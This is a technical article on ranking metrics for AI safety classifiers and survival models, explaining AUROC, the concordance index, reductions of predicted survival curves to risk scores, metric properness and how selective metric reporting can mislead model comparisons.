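# Ranking metrics for AI safety classifiers and the reduction of predicted distributions to scores

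## Ranking by pairs: AUROC, the concordance index and what counts as gaming

A ranking metric measures how well a predictive model orders cases, ignoring the size of its scores. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a message to a chatbot is harmful, the usual choice is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. For outcomes that arrive after some time, such as death after a diagnosis, it is the concordance index, or C-index. *The C-index Multiverse* (Sierra, McLean and colleagues, 2025) traces the C-index to a 1982 proposal by Frank Harrell and colleagues, who meant it as an extension of AUROC. Both metrics count pairs of cases. The C-index has a complication that AUROC seems to lack, because many survival models predict a whole curve for each person, and someone usually has to reduce that curve to one number before counting pairs.

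### Safety classifiers and their two kinds of error

A safety classifier is a model that flags harmful requests or outputs, usually so that another part of the system can block them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs classifiers as separate AI systems alongside its model Fable 5. When a classifier flags a request about a topic such as biology or hacking, a less capable model answers instead. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic had tuned the classifiers cautiously, knowing that they would catch some harmless requests, and they flagged something in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

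A classifier's decision to flag is usually based on a probability. Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to flag unsafe content, produces "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token (a word or piece of a word). *TWGuard* (2026), a study of such guards in a local language setting, derives the classifier's score from the probability of that token. General-purpose models can also be used as classifiers. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave them a multiple-choice question with two options, flag or do not flag, and used the probability each model assigned to "flag" as its prediction.

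To act on a probability, an operator needs a threshold. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a guard for Bangla-language models that refuses any prompt whose unsafe probability is at least 0.43, with a lower threshold of 0.35 reserved for deployments that need to catch more harmful prompts. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, and some of those will be on harmless prompts. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags. These two rates and the threshold make up the operating point.

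The two rates can differ widely between models. Hu found that, on the same set of items, Llama-3.1-8B flagged about 92% of the harmful content and 85% of the benign content, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 46% of the harmful content and only 10% of the benign. It is hard to tell from these four numbers which model separates harmful from benign content better, since one may simply flag more of everything. A fall in false alarms is ambiguous for the same reason. In August 2026 a retrained classifier cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A higher threshold for flagging could have produced a similar drop without making the classifier any better at telling harmful from benign content, so it matters that Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research content.

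A ranking metric avoids the problem by considering every threshold at once. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a paper on guard models, adds a practical reason to use one: the ratio of harmful to harmless traffic, which is needed to set a threshold well, is often unknown. The paper therefore reports a threshold-free ranking metric (a relative of AUROC based on precision and recall) alongside a score at the fixed threshold of 0.5.

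### AUROC by counting pairs

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) equates it with the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney statistic, a rank test from the 1940s. *powerROC* (2025) describes how to estimate it by comparing every positive case with every negative one and calculating the proportion of pairs in which the positive case scores higher.

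A classifier might give three harmful prompts probabilities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40, and three benign prompts probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Matching each harmful prompt with each benign prompt gives nine pairs.

| | Benign, 0.60 | Benign, 0.30 | Benign, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful, 0.60 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful, 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The entries add up to 7.5, so the AUROC is 7.5/9, or 0.83. Perfect separation would give 1, and coin-flipping 0.5 on average.

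AUROC is named for the area under a curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. The curve starts with the threshold above every score, where the classifier flags nothing. At a threshold of 0.90, the classifier flags one of the three harmful prompts and no benign ones. At 0.60 it flags two harmful prompts and one benign, and at 0.40 it flags all three harmful prompts and still only one benign. When straight lines join the points, the area under the curve is 5/6, or 0.83 again.

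Researchers use AUROC to rank safety systems. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), for instance, tests four public safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and ShieldGemma, on one evaluation set and reports each one's AUROC and its true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### When the outcome is a time

Survival analysis deals with time-to-event data, which record how long it takes for something to happen, such as death, relapse or the failure of a machine. Such data are awkward to analyse because studies end before everyone has had the event. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (Wang, Li and Reddy, 2017) gives the example of six people whom a study follows for twelve months. Two have the event, two reach the end of the study without it, and two withdraw or lose touch partway through. For the last four, the researchers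 know only that the event had not happened by a certain time. This is called right-censoring, and it is the most common kind of censoring. Researchers can seldom leave censored people out, because in many datasets they are the majority.

A survival model's prediction for one person can be a survival curve, S(t), which gives the probability that the event has not happened by time t. The curve starts at 1 and never rises. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (Haider, Hoehn and colleagues, 2018) shows one for a group of patients with stage-4 stomach cancer, of whom 95% live at least two months and half live at least eleven. Curves for individual patients, which take account of factors such as age and blood tests, can look quite different. In the same paper, the predicted median survival was 2.6 months for one patient and well over a year for another.

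The hazard is the rate at which the event occurs among those who have not yet had it. If 20 people out of 100 die in the first year and another 20 in the second, the number of deaths stays the same but the yearly hazard rises from 20 in 100 to 20 in 80. In continuous time, the hazard is h(t) = f(t)/S(t), where f(t) is the density of event times. Adding up the hazard from the start to t gives the cumulative hazard H(t), which contains the same information as the survival curve S(t) because H(t) = −ln S(t). A survival probability of one half corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.69, and as the probability approaches zero, the cumulative hazard grows without limit.

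### The concordance index

The C-index needs a risk score for each person, with a higher score meaning that the model expects the event sooner. It is the share of comparable pairs in which the person with the earlier event had the higher risk score. A pair is comparable when the data settle who had the event first, and that requires the earlier of the two recorded times to be an actual event and not a censoring time. In symbols, Harrell's estimator is

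C = ( Σᵢ Σⱼ Δᵢ · 1[Tᵢ < Tⱼ] · 1[Mᵢ > Mⱼ] ) / ( Σᵢ Σⱼ Δᵢ · 1[Tᵢ < Tⱼ] )

where Tᵢ is the recorded time for person i, Mᵢ is the risk score, Δᵢ is 1 if the event was seen and 0 if the person is censored, and each square bracket counts 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The bottom line counts comparable pairs and the top line counts those in the right order.

Haider and colleagues work through a case with five people, to whom it helps to give names.

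| Person | Month of death | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 6 |
| Bob | 3 | 3 |
| Cara | 4 | 5 |
| Dan | 6 | 2 |
| Eve | 9 | 4 |

With all five deaths on record, all ten pairs are comparable. The model ranks three pairs in the wrong order (Bob and Cara, Bob and Eve, Dan and Eve), so C is 7/10.

Now suppose that the risk scores are the same, but that Cara moved abroad in month 4 instead of dying, and the researchers lost track of her. Her pairs with Ann and Bob stay in, because both died while she was still under observation. Her pairs with Dan and Eve drop out, because nobody knows whether she outlived them. The model had ordered both of those pairs correctly, so C falls to 5/8, or 0.625. If the researchers had instead lost track of Bob, in month 3, his pairs with Cara, Dan and Eve would have dropped out. Those pairs include two of the model's three errors, so C would have risen to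 6/7, or 0.86.

A sample of five people exaggerates the effect, but some of it remains in larger samples. In simulations from *Evaluating Survival Models*, a guide to the Python library scikit-survival, Harrell's estimator starts to overstate performance once roughly 49% of a sample of 1,000 is censored. An alternative by Uno and colleagues gives extra weight to events that censoring could easily have hidden, and stays closer to the true value under heavy censoring. An author could therefore report at least two different numbers as the "C-index".

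AUROC turns out to be a special case. Go back to the six prompts and give every harmful one an event time of 0 and every benign one an event time of 1, with no censoring. Six prompts make fifteen pairs. The three pairs of harmful prompts have equal times and so are not comparable, and neither are the three pairs of benign prompts. What remains is the nine harmful–benign pairs of the earlier table, and a pair is in the right order when the harmful prompt has the higher score. One detail needs care. Harrell's formula, as written above, gives no credit for tied scores and would return 7/9; only with the half credit for ties, which Sierra and colleagues include in a more general version of the formula, does the result equal the AUROC of 7.5/9. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (2025) places the C-index between two older measures in this way. With a two-valued outcome it is AUROC, and with continuous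 outcomes it is Kendall's tau, a standard rank correlation, moved from its usual scale of −1 to 1 onto a scale of 0 to 1. (For the five uncensored people tau is 0.4, and halfway between 0.4 and 1 is 0.7.)

### Calibration and properness

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In Haider and colleagues' example, if a weather forecaster gives ten days a 30% chance of rain and twenty days an 80% chance, it should rain on about three of the ten and sixteen of the twenty. Ranking metrics cannot detect miscalibration. A classifier that gave every harmful prompt 0.52 and every benign prompt 0.51 would have a perfect AUROC and nearly useless probabilities. One that gave every prompt the overall rate of harm would have good calibration and an AUROC of 0.5. Real moderators are also miscalibrated. All six general-purpose models in Hu's benchmark were overconfident,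 and a single correction factor per model cut calibration error 2.8- to 6-fold without changing the order of the model's confidence scores.

A metric is proper if no prediction has a better expected score than the true distribution. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (coded 1 or 0), is proper. If the true chance that a prompt is harmful is 0.3, reporting 0.3 gives an expected squared gap of 0.21, against 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.30 for reporting zero. The absolute gap is improper because its expected value is 0.42 for reporting 0.3 but only 0.30 for reporting zero, so a forecaster scores better by reporting no risk. Sierra and colleagues, reviewing earlier proofs, note that several common forms of the C-index are also improper. Under one popular form, due to Antolini and colleagues, a wrong survival distribution can have a higher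 expected score than the true one.

### What "gaming" can mean

The simplest kind of gaming is to choose which version of a metric to report after seeing the results. A C-index that ranks people by their predicted survival at one fixed date can take a different value for each date. Sonabend, Bender and Vollmer (2021) warn in *Avoiding C-hacking when evaluating survival distribution predictions with discrimination measures* that an author could pick whichever date makes a favoured model look best. Every figure in the resulting table would be correct, but the reader would not know how many others the author had looked at.

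Unfair comparisons also happen by accident. The Cox model, the standard regression for survival data, readily yields one risk score per person, while a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees, yields survival curves. An analyst who passes each output to whichever concordance function accepts it, then compares the results, has treated the models differently, perhaps without noticing. Sonabend and colleagues originally called this mismatch C-hacking, and they allow that such manipulation may be "deliberate or otherwise". Sierra and colleagues use the term for selective reporting, and it can sensibly cover both. Comparisons that could lead to this mistake are common. Sonabend and colleagues kept nine articles from a search of the medical literature, and all nine compared Cox-type models with random survival forests. They found that such papers often don't say how they evaluated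 the curves.

Developers can also train a model towards one variant. DeepHit, a neural network for survival prediction, has a training objective that encourages the same ordering that Antolini's form of the C-index measures. In a breast cancer analysis by Sierra and colleagues, it ranked first under that form and last under the others. Whether this counts as gaming is debatable. Training a model towards the metric used to evaluate it is ordinary machine learning, and if a clinic needs what the variant measures, the model is a reasonable choice. The practice becomes a problem when the metric is improper, because training can then pull predictions away from the true probabilities, or when readers assume that a model that does best on one variant is best in general. Fixing the metric in advance stops people from picking a flattering variant afterwards, but it doesn't stop developers from building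 a model for the chosen variant.

All of this depends on there being more than one way to turn a model's prediction into the score used to rank pairs, with different ways giving different rankings. Suppose a survival model gives one patient a 90% chance of surviving a year and a 20% chance of surviving five, and gives another chances of 70% and 50%. The second patient is at higher risk over one year, and the first over five. A classifier that outputs a single probability of harm appears to avoid this problem, because cases can be ranked directly by that probability, and stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change their order. But many safety systems output more than a single probability, such as a probability for each of several kinds of harm, a grade of severity, a score for every token or a prediction of when an AI agent will fail. This raises the question of which comparisons of AI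 classifiers, judges and models can go wrong in the way that C-index comparisons do, and how to keep them like for like.

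## Ways of turning a predicted survival curve into one risk score

A reduction is a rule that turns a predicted survival curve into the single risk score that the C-index usually requires. Sonabend and colleagues count any function from a predicted distribution to a number as a reduction, so there are infinitely many possible reductions, though researchers mostly use a handful. Antolini's index, mentioned above with DeepHit, avoids the reduction by comparing the curves directly.

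To see how these methods differ, suppose a model predicts the following survival probabilities for two patients at the end of years 1, 2 and 3.

| | S(1) | S(2) | S(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Patient B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

B has a dangerous first year and does fairly well afterwards. A will probably get through the first two years but not the third. It isn't obvious which is at higher risk, and different reductions rank them in different orders.

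### Risk by a fixed date

The simplest risk score is M = 1 − S(t₀), the predicted probability that the event happens by a chosen date t₀. At year 1 the score is 0.10 for A and 0.30 for B, and at year 2 it is 0.20 for A and 0.35 for B, so B has the higher risk on both dates. At year 3 it is 0.70 for A and 0.40 for B, so A has the higher risk.

Doctors and patients find this kind of number easy to understand, and a five-year risk is often what they want to know. But the ranking can depend on the date chosen, because when two people's predicted survival curves cross, their order reverses. Software sometimes chooses the date without drawing attention to it. According to Sierra and colleagues, the R package SurvMetrics uses the median of the observed event times if the user doesn't supply a date.

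### Predicted survival time

Another option is to rank people by their predicted survival time. Qi, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *An Effective Meaningful Way to Evaluate Survival Models*, give the two usual versions. The mean survival time is the area under the whole curve, ∫₀^∞ S(t) dt, and the median is the time at which S(t) falls to 0.5. Either one needs a minus sign to become a risk score, because a longer predicted time means a lower risk.

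The mean often can't be computed because predicted curves end too early. A typical curve ends at the last recorded time in the training data, and it ends above zero unless everyone still under observation had the event at that time. The median only requires the curve to fall to 0.5, which is one reason Qi and colleagues prefer it, but some curves end before falling that far. For example, A's median is 3 years, but B has no median because its curve stops at 0.60.

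Researchers handle a missing median in several ways. *Random forests for survival data*, a comparison of forest methods, ranks people by their median survival time and, when a curve doesn't reach the median, uses the furthest quantile it does reach. For B that would be the time by which 40% of such patients have died, which is 3 years, so B would tie with A. Qi and colleagues instead extend a straight line from the start of the curve through its last point. B's line reaches 0.5 at 3.75 years, so A gets the higher risk score.

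If the score is the mean, the order can reverse depending on how unfinished curves are brought down to zero. One method drops every curve to zero immediately after the last recorded time. If the curves are flat between the yearly figures, this gives a mean of 2.7 years for A and 2.35 for B, so B is at higher risk. Extending the curves in a straight line instead gives about 2.9 years for A and 3.7 for B, so A is at higher risk.

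Both repairs can produce strange numbers. Sonabend and colleagues show a survival curve from a rat dataset that ends at time 104 with a survival probability of 0.81. If the curve drops to zero there, the median survival time is 104, the end of the study. If it follows the straight line instead, the median is about 274.

### Expected mortality

Sonabend and colleagues recommend a reduction that needs no guess about what happens after the data end. It adds up the cumulative hazard over the recorded times:

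M = Σₜ H(t) = Σₜ −ln S(t)

Hemant Ishwaran and colleagues, who developed random survival forests, proposed this sum as a measure of expected mortality among people similar to the patient. The sum is 0.11 + 0.22 + 1.20 = 1.53 for A and 0.36 + 0.43 + 0.51 = 1.30 for B, so A is at higher risk.

Nearly four fifths of A's total comes from year 3. The logarithm changes faster as survival approaches zero, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 0.12 to the sum, while a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 0.69. If the model had predicted 0.01 for A in year 3, the total would have been 4.9. A prediction of 0.001 would have made it 7.2, and a prediction of zero would have made it infinite. Models rarely have much evidence to distinguish a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 1,000 chance, particularly at the end of a curve, where few people remain under observation. Sierra and colleagues had to add a small constant before they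 could calculate the sum, because some models predicted a survival probability of exactly zero for some high-risk patients.

Stopping the sum earlier would prevent this, but the order would then depend on the stopping point. Over the first two years alone, the totals are 0.33 for A and 0.79 for B, which reverses the order again. The spacing of the times also matters, since a curve with more points late in the study contributes more late terms. Sierra and colleagues therefore interpolated all the models' curves onto a common grid before summing.

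### Restricted mean survival time

Their own suggestion is the restricted mean survival time, which is the area under the curve up to a set horizon T*:

M = −∫₀^{T*} S(t) dt

This area is the expected number of years that the person survives within the horizon. It always exists, because survival probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and the horizon is finite, and it hardly changes if a late probability of 0.01 becomes 0.001. With a horizon of three years and curves that stay flat between the yearly figures, A's area is 1 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.7 and B's is 1 + 0.7 + 0.65 = 2.35, so B is at higher risk. Dropping the curves to zero after year 3 also gave 2.7 and 2.35, because that repair computes the restricted mean. Sierra and colleagues use a simpler approximation that sums the values at the end of each year. It gives 2.00 for A and 1.95 for B, so the gap is smaller but the order is the same.

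The analyst still has to choose the horizon, and the choice can change the ranking. If both curves stayed flat after year 3, A would be at higher risk for any horizon beyond about 4.2 years. But the analyst can set the horizon in advance from medical knowledge, for example at ten years, which leaves less room to choose it after seeing the results. A sensible stopping point for expected mortality, by contrast, depends on where the models' predictions approach zero. Sierra and colleagues concede that patients and clinicians may find a restricted mean harder to interpret than a five-year risk.

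### Antolini's index

Antolini, Boracchi and Biganzoli (2005), in *A time dependent discrimination index for survival data*, took a different approach. They had a model of breast cancer relapse in which the effects of some patient characteristics changed over time, so one fixed ranking of patients wouldn't do. Their index compares the two curves in a pair at the moment when the first of the two people has the event:

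C_td = P( S(Tᵢ | xᵢ) < S(Tᵢ | xⱼ) | Tᵢ < Tⱼ )

Here xᵢ is the model's input data for person i. A pair is ranked correctly if the person who had the event first had the lower predicted survival at the time of that event. For A and B, the prediction is correct if B dies first in year 1 or 2, or if A dies first in year 3. No single risk score per person could reproduce this, because the predicted ranking of A and B reverses in year 3.

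With Antolini's index, the analyst no longer has to pick a date or a horizon, but the index works only for models that predict curves. For a support vector machine trained to output one risk score, the analyst can compute Harrell's C-index but not Antolini's. Comparing that Harrell figure with a survival forest's Antolini figure would be C-hacking. Antolini's original index also does not adjust for censoring.

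### When all the methods agree

Under proportional hazards, none of these choices affects the ranking. A proportional hazards model, of which the Cox model is the standard example, assumes that one person's hazard is a constant multiple of another's. In terms of survival curves,

S(t | x) = S₀(t)^r

where S₀ is a baseline curve that everyone shares and r is the person's relative risk. Since S₀(t) is between 0 and 1, raising it to a higher power makes it smaller at every time. A baseline of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 becomes 0.81, 0.64 and 0.36 for someone with twice the hazard.

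The higher-risk person therefore has the higher 1 − S(t) at every date. That person also has a smaller area under the survival curve up to any horizon, and an earlier median if it exists. Expected mortality is r times the baseline sum, so it doubles in this example. Antolini's index gives the same ranking because the higher-risk person's curve is lower at every possible event time.

The methods above agree when the predicted curves don't cross, which can happen even without proportional hazards. If one person's curve is lower throughout, every method ranks that person as the higher risk, apart from awkward cases such as a missing median. Curves can cross when a model allows effects to change over time, as survival forests and many neural networks do, and the methods can then disagree. This doesn't establish how often the choice of method changes which model scores best on real data.

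### Risk by a fixed date can penalise the truth

Disagreement between the methods is more worrying because ranking people by their risk at a fixed date, which is one of the methods, doesn't guarantee that the true model gets the highest c-index. Blanche, Kattan and Gerds (2019) show this in *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks*.

A five-year risk predicts whether the event happens within five years, but the C-index measures how well the scores match the order in which events happen. If one patient dies in year 2 and another in year 4, a good five-year prediction might give them the same risk, because both died within five years. The C-index still counts them as a pair to put in order.

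Blanche and colleagues construct an extreme case. Each patient has a marker Z, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and the true survival curve is

S(t) = exp( −t^k ), with k = e^Z

At t = 1 the marker has no effect, because 1 raised to any power is 1. Every patient has the same risk of about 63% by that date. A model that predicted this correctly would give every patient the same score, so its C-index would be 50%.

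But the marker does affect when events happen. At high values they cluster around time 1, while at low values many happen almost immediately and most of the others much later. A Cox model that uses the marker can therefore order many pairs correctly, and its C-index with follow-up to time 1.2 is 61.9%. This is higher than the C-index of the true risks, even though the model assigns different risks at time 1 to people whose risks are identical. Ending follow-up at time 1 doesn't fix this, because the marker's C-index then rises to 67.9%.

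Their remedy is to match the metric to the prediction. The time-dependent AUC at date t uses only pairs in which one person has had the event by t and the other hasn't:

AUC_t = P( M₁ > M₂ | T₁ ≤ t, T₂ > t ), with half credit for tied scores

In the example it is 50% for both the Cox model and the true risks. More generally, no score can beat the true risk by date t on this metric. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about hypothesis tests, which implies that ranking people by the true risk gives the highest possible true-positive rate at every false-positive rate, and so the largest area under the curve.

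Blanche and colleagues also show that if some fixed score puts people in the same order as their true hazards at every moment, then the true risk by any date reaches the highest possible C-index. Data generated by a Cox model with constant effects meet this condition. But the condition concerns the true distribution, which is unknown, so an analyst can't meet it by choosing a well-behaved model, such as the Cox model in the example. Blanche and colleagues still see a use for the C-index when the aim is to predict the order of events.

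### Antolini's index can penalise it too

Antolini's index uses the whole curve and no fixed date, but it is also improper. Rindt, Hu and colleagues proved this in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021).

The counterexample has two groups of equal size. People in the first group can have the event only between times 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. People in the second can have it only between 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on up to 9 and 10. Within each group, all five intervals are equally likely. Each of the first group's intervals comes just before one of the second group's, so the first group's true survival curve is never above the second's. When the true curves are used as predictions, Antolini's index therefore counts a pair with one person from each group as correct only if the person from the first group has the event first. Ignoring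 censoring, that happens in 60% of such pairs.

A model that predicts false curves could score higher than one that predicts the true curves. Only one group can have events at any given moment, so Rindt and colleagues drew false curves that cross repeatedly as they fall, with the lower curve always belonging to the group that can have events at that moment. In a sample of 1,000 from the true distribution, the true curves scored 0.541 and the false ones 0.749. The maximum possible score is 0.75, because half of all pairs come from the same group and get half credit as ties.

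In general, Antolini's index for two groups is highest when the group with the higher true *hazard* at any given time also has the lower predicted *survival* at that time. True survival curves don't always meet this condition, because survival at a given time depends on all the hazard accumulated up to then.

Rindt and colleagues recommend the right-censored log-likelihood instead. For each observed event, it takes the logarithm of the predicted density at the event time, and for each censored person, the logarithm of the predicted survival probability at the censoring time. They prove that it is proper if censoring is independent of the event time given the person's characteristics. In the two-group example, it gave the true curves −1.4 and the false ones −11.0. Unlike a C-index, it needs a density, and many survival models predict only a curve with steps.

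The Brier score is proper for yes-or-no outcomes, but it needs weights to account for censored people, and the usual weights assume that censoring doesn't depend on people's characteristics. Rindt and colleagues broke that assumption by censoring 90% of people heavily and the remaining 10% not at all. A false distribution then scored better than the true one at the chosen date, with a Brier score of 0.204 against 0.220 (lower is better).

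### Ranking by the hazard

*A Proper Concordance Index for Time-Varying Risk* (Gandy and Matcham, 2023) works out which risk scores favour the true distribution. It lets the score change over time and compares the two people in each pair by their scores at the time of the first event. This covers all the methods above. A score of −S(t) at time t gives Antolini's index, while −S(t₀) for a fixed date t₀, or minus the median, is a score that stays constant over time.

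They call a concordance index proper if, with unlimited data, no other score could give a higher value. They prove that this holds exactly when the score puts two people in the same order as their true hazards at the time of the first event. The order must match at essentially every time when both are still under observation and their hazards differ. The hazard itself is the obvious score that satisfies this.

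Patients A and B show why. Suppose the predicted curves are exactly right. Among patients alive at the start of each year, the hazards in years 1, 2 and 3 are 0.10, 0.11 and 0.63 for A and 0.30, 0.07 and 0.08 for B. In year 2, the hazard and the survival probability rank the two patients differently. B has the lower survival probability, but only because of the high hazard in year 1. Among patients who survive year 1, those like B are less likely to die in year 2 than those like A.

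The next table describes many pairs of patients, one like A and one like B. For each year, it gives the probability that A dies that year and B survives beyond it, and the probability of the reverse.

| Year of first death | A dies first | B dies first | Lower survival | Higher hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.270 | B | B |
| 2 | 0.065 | 0.040 | B | A |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.015 | A | A |

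For example, A dies in year 2 with probability 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 and B survives beyond that year with probability 0.65, and the product is 0.065. The six probabilities add up to 0.76. The remaining pairs aren't comparable, because both patients die in the same year or both outlive the study.

A risk score selects one cell from each row, or half of both cells if it ties the patients. The C-index is the sum of the selected cells divided by 0.76, so it is highest when the score selects the larger cell in every row. Ranking by hazard does this and gives 0.635/0.76, or 0.84. Antolini's index uses the smaller cell in year 2 and comes to 0.80. If a model wrongly predicted A's survival at year 2 as 0.60 instead of 0.80, Antolini's index would use the larger cell and rise to 0.84.

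The single-number reductions do worse, even though they all come from the same, perfectly accurate curves. Expected mortality ranks A higher throughout and scores 0.57. One-year risk and the three-year restricted mean rank B higher throughout and score 0.43, which is worse than chance.

Gandy and Matcham's proof extends the argument to continuous time. In a very short interval in which both people are still under observation, the chance that a given person has the event is that person's hazard multiplied by the length of the interval. Correctly ordered pairs therefore accumulate at a rate equal to the hazard of whichever person the score ranks higher, or to the average of the two hazards if the scores are tied. The score does not affect the number of comparable pairs.

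The rigorous proof splits the running count of correctly ordered pairs into its accumulated rate and a martingale, a random fluctuation that averages out to zero. The expected count therefore depends only on the rate, which is highest when the larger hazard gets the higher score at every moment, so no score can do better than ranking by hazard. A score that gives the wrong order, or a tie, for any length of time while the hazards differ has a lower expected count over that period. The loss can't be recovered later because ranking by hazard already achieves the maximum rate at every other moment.

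So if two people's true hazards cross while both are under observation, any fixed score per person will put them in the wrong order on one side of the crossing. Changing the horizon of a restricted mean or the date of a fixed-time risk can't fix this.

The hazard-based index is older than the theorem. Kejžar and Stare (2021), in *A note on generalisations of the concordance index for survival data*, trace this type of index to work by Patrick Heagerty and Yingye Zheng in 2005 and by Stare and colleagues in 2011. They too prefer it to Antolini's, on the grounds that a change in risk affects the hazard immediately, while the survival curve also reflects all earlier risk, which dilutes the change.

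### A simulation with crossing hazards

Gandy and Matcham tested the indices on 100 simulated datasets, each with 2,000 people in two groups. One group has a constant hazard of 0.5 and the other has a hazard equal to t, so the second group starts out safer and becomes the riskier one at t = 0.5. Observation ends at 1.1, with a little random censoring before that. They compared the true model with three wrong ones:

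- Model 1 makes the rising hazard ten times too high after t = 0.5.
- Model 2 halves the constant hazard.
- Model 3 halves the rising hazard.

The table gives each model's average concordance and the number of datasets in which the true model had the highest score or tied for it.

| Risk score | True model | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Times true model came top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard at first event | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 98 |
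| Survival at first event (Antolini) | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Risk by 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 100 |
| Risk by 1.05 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 4 |
| Median survival time | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 4 |
| Time when survival reaches 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 96 |

Antolini's index was never highest for the true model. This is because the true hazards cross at t = 0.5, but the survival curves don't cross until t = 1, when the second group's accumulated risk catches up. Between those times, the index ranks the wrong group as riskier. The errors in models 1 and 2 happen to make their survival curves cross earlier, at about t = 0.53 and t = 0.5, close to where the true hazards cross, which raises the index.

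The hazard-based index put the true model on top 98 times, but model 1 tied with it every time. Model 1 orders the groups correctly at every moment, and the size of the difference between them doesn't affect a ranking. Risk by time 0.5 put the true model on top 100 times, which is even less informative because all four models tied in every dataset. Ranking people by the time at which their survival reaches 0.75 worked nearly as well as the hazard at picking out the true model, though the true model usually tied with model 3. An analyst with real data couldn't know that 0.75 was a better threshold than 0.5.

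Gandy and Matcham chose this set-up to show that such failures are possible, and say that further work is needed to find out how typical they are. Medical examples are easy to think of, such as surgery that raises the risk of death at first and lowers it later. In a second experiment, they gave one group a hazard of 6 until time 0.1 and 1 afterwards, and the other group a steady hazard of 1.4. They then estimated each group's survival curve from data on 2,000 people. The estimated curves were close to the truth, but their concordance was 0.57 with the hazard-based index and 0.51 with all the other scores. The two true survival curves don't cross within the study, so the survival-based methods all ranked the groups in the same order, and that order was wrong for most of the follow-up.

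The choice of score can also affect training. Gandy and Matcham trained one version of DeepHit with its usual Antolini-style term and another with a hazard-based term, on simulated data in which the groups' hazards swap after time 5. The hazard-based version learned the pattern correctly, apart from some noise. In the Antolini-style version, the predicted cumulative hazards crossed at time 7, although the true ones do not meet until time 10. Each version scored 0.69 on its own index, so a developer could not have detected the error from either score.

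### What the theorem leaves open

Using the hazard as a risk score means estimating it, which is harder than estimating a survival probability because the hazard depends on how steeply the curve is falling. Many models predict step curves, which are flat between sudden drops. Gandy and Matcham smoothed the estimated curves before taking the slope, and they warn that the method may be less practical with fewer data. Small errors in the curve are also more likely to change a ranking by hazard than a ranking by survival probability. If the model had put B's survival at year 2 at 0.60 instead of 0.65, B's hazard in that year would have risen from 0.07 to 0.14 and overtaken A's, but the order of the survival probabilities would have stayed the same. The analyst also has to choose how much to smooth, and could try several settings as easily as several dates.

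More fundamentally, the theorem only compares the true model with other models. In practice, the models being compared are nearly always all wrong to some extent, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the less wrong one will score higher. In the simulation, model 1 sets one group's hazard at ten times its true value for more than half of the study, yet it scores higher than model 3, which sets that hazard at half its true value.

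Part of the explanation is that ranking by hazard, like any ranking, can't detect miscalibration. *The C-index illusion* (2026) therefore supplements the C-index with a test of whether event times fall evenly across each model's predicted quantiles, and with a version of the Brier score that covers the whole curve. Either check could in principle show that model 1's predicted probabilities are badly off.

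Ranking by hazard identifies who is in most danger at a given moment among people who have survived so far. The theorem also does not establish that this is the right ranking for a particular purpose. A doctor advising a patient about the next five years needs the five-year risk, and the time-dependent AUC is proper for that. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should choose a metric that fits the model's purpose and state their assumptions about censoring, which evaluations often leave implicit.

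Finally, some models don't provide a hazard. For a Cox model with constant effects, the ordinary risk score works instead because it ranks people by their predicted hazards. But a support vector machine that outputs only a risk score has no survival curve from which to calculate a hazard, so the hazard-based index can't compare it with a survival forest on the same basis.

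## How the choice of risk score changes which survival model wins

When predicted survival curves cross, different risk scores can rank the same people differently. Only real data can show whether this also changes which model scores best. This matters because researchers rely heavily on the C-index. More than 80% of the studies in *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer* used Harrell's version to evaluate their models. Sonabend and colleagues and Sierra and colleagues each calculated the C-index in many ways for a set of models and looked at which model won.

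### What published comparisons leave out

Sonabend and colleagues searched PubMed, a database of medical literature, for papers that compared machine learning survival models by concordance, and found 22. They dropped those without a machine learning model or a discrimination measure, and those in which every model gave only risk scores. That left the nine comparisons of Cox-type models with random survival forests mentioned earlier.

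Such a comparison requires turning the forest's curves into risk scores, and the software often does this without the user choosing a method. The packages randomForestSRC and scikit-survival both use expected mortality, the sum of the cumulative hazard. The package ranger returns only curves, so one of the nine studies used another package to compute the same sum. Sonabend and colleagues also looked at nine papers and packages they already knew. Three of these used time-dependent indices such as Antolini's, four compared survival probabilities at a chosen time, and two compared a summary such as the mean.

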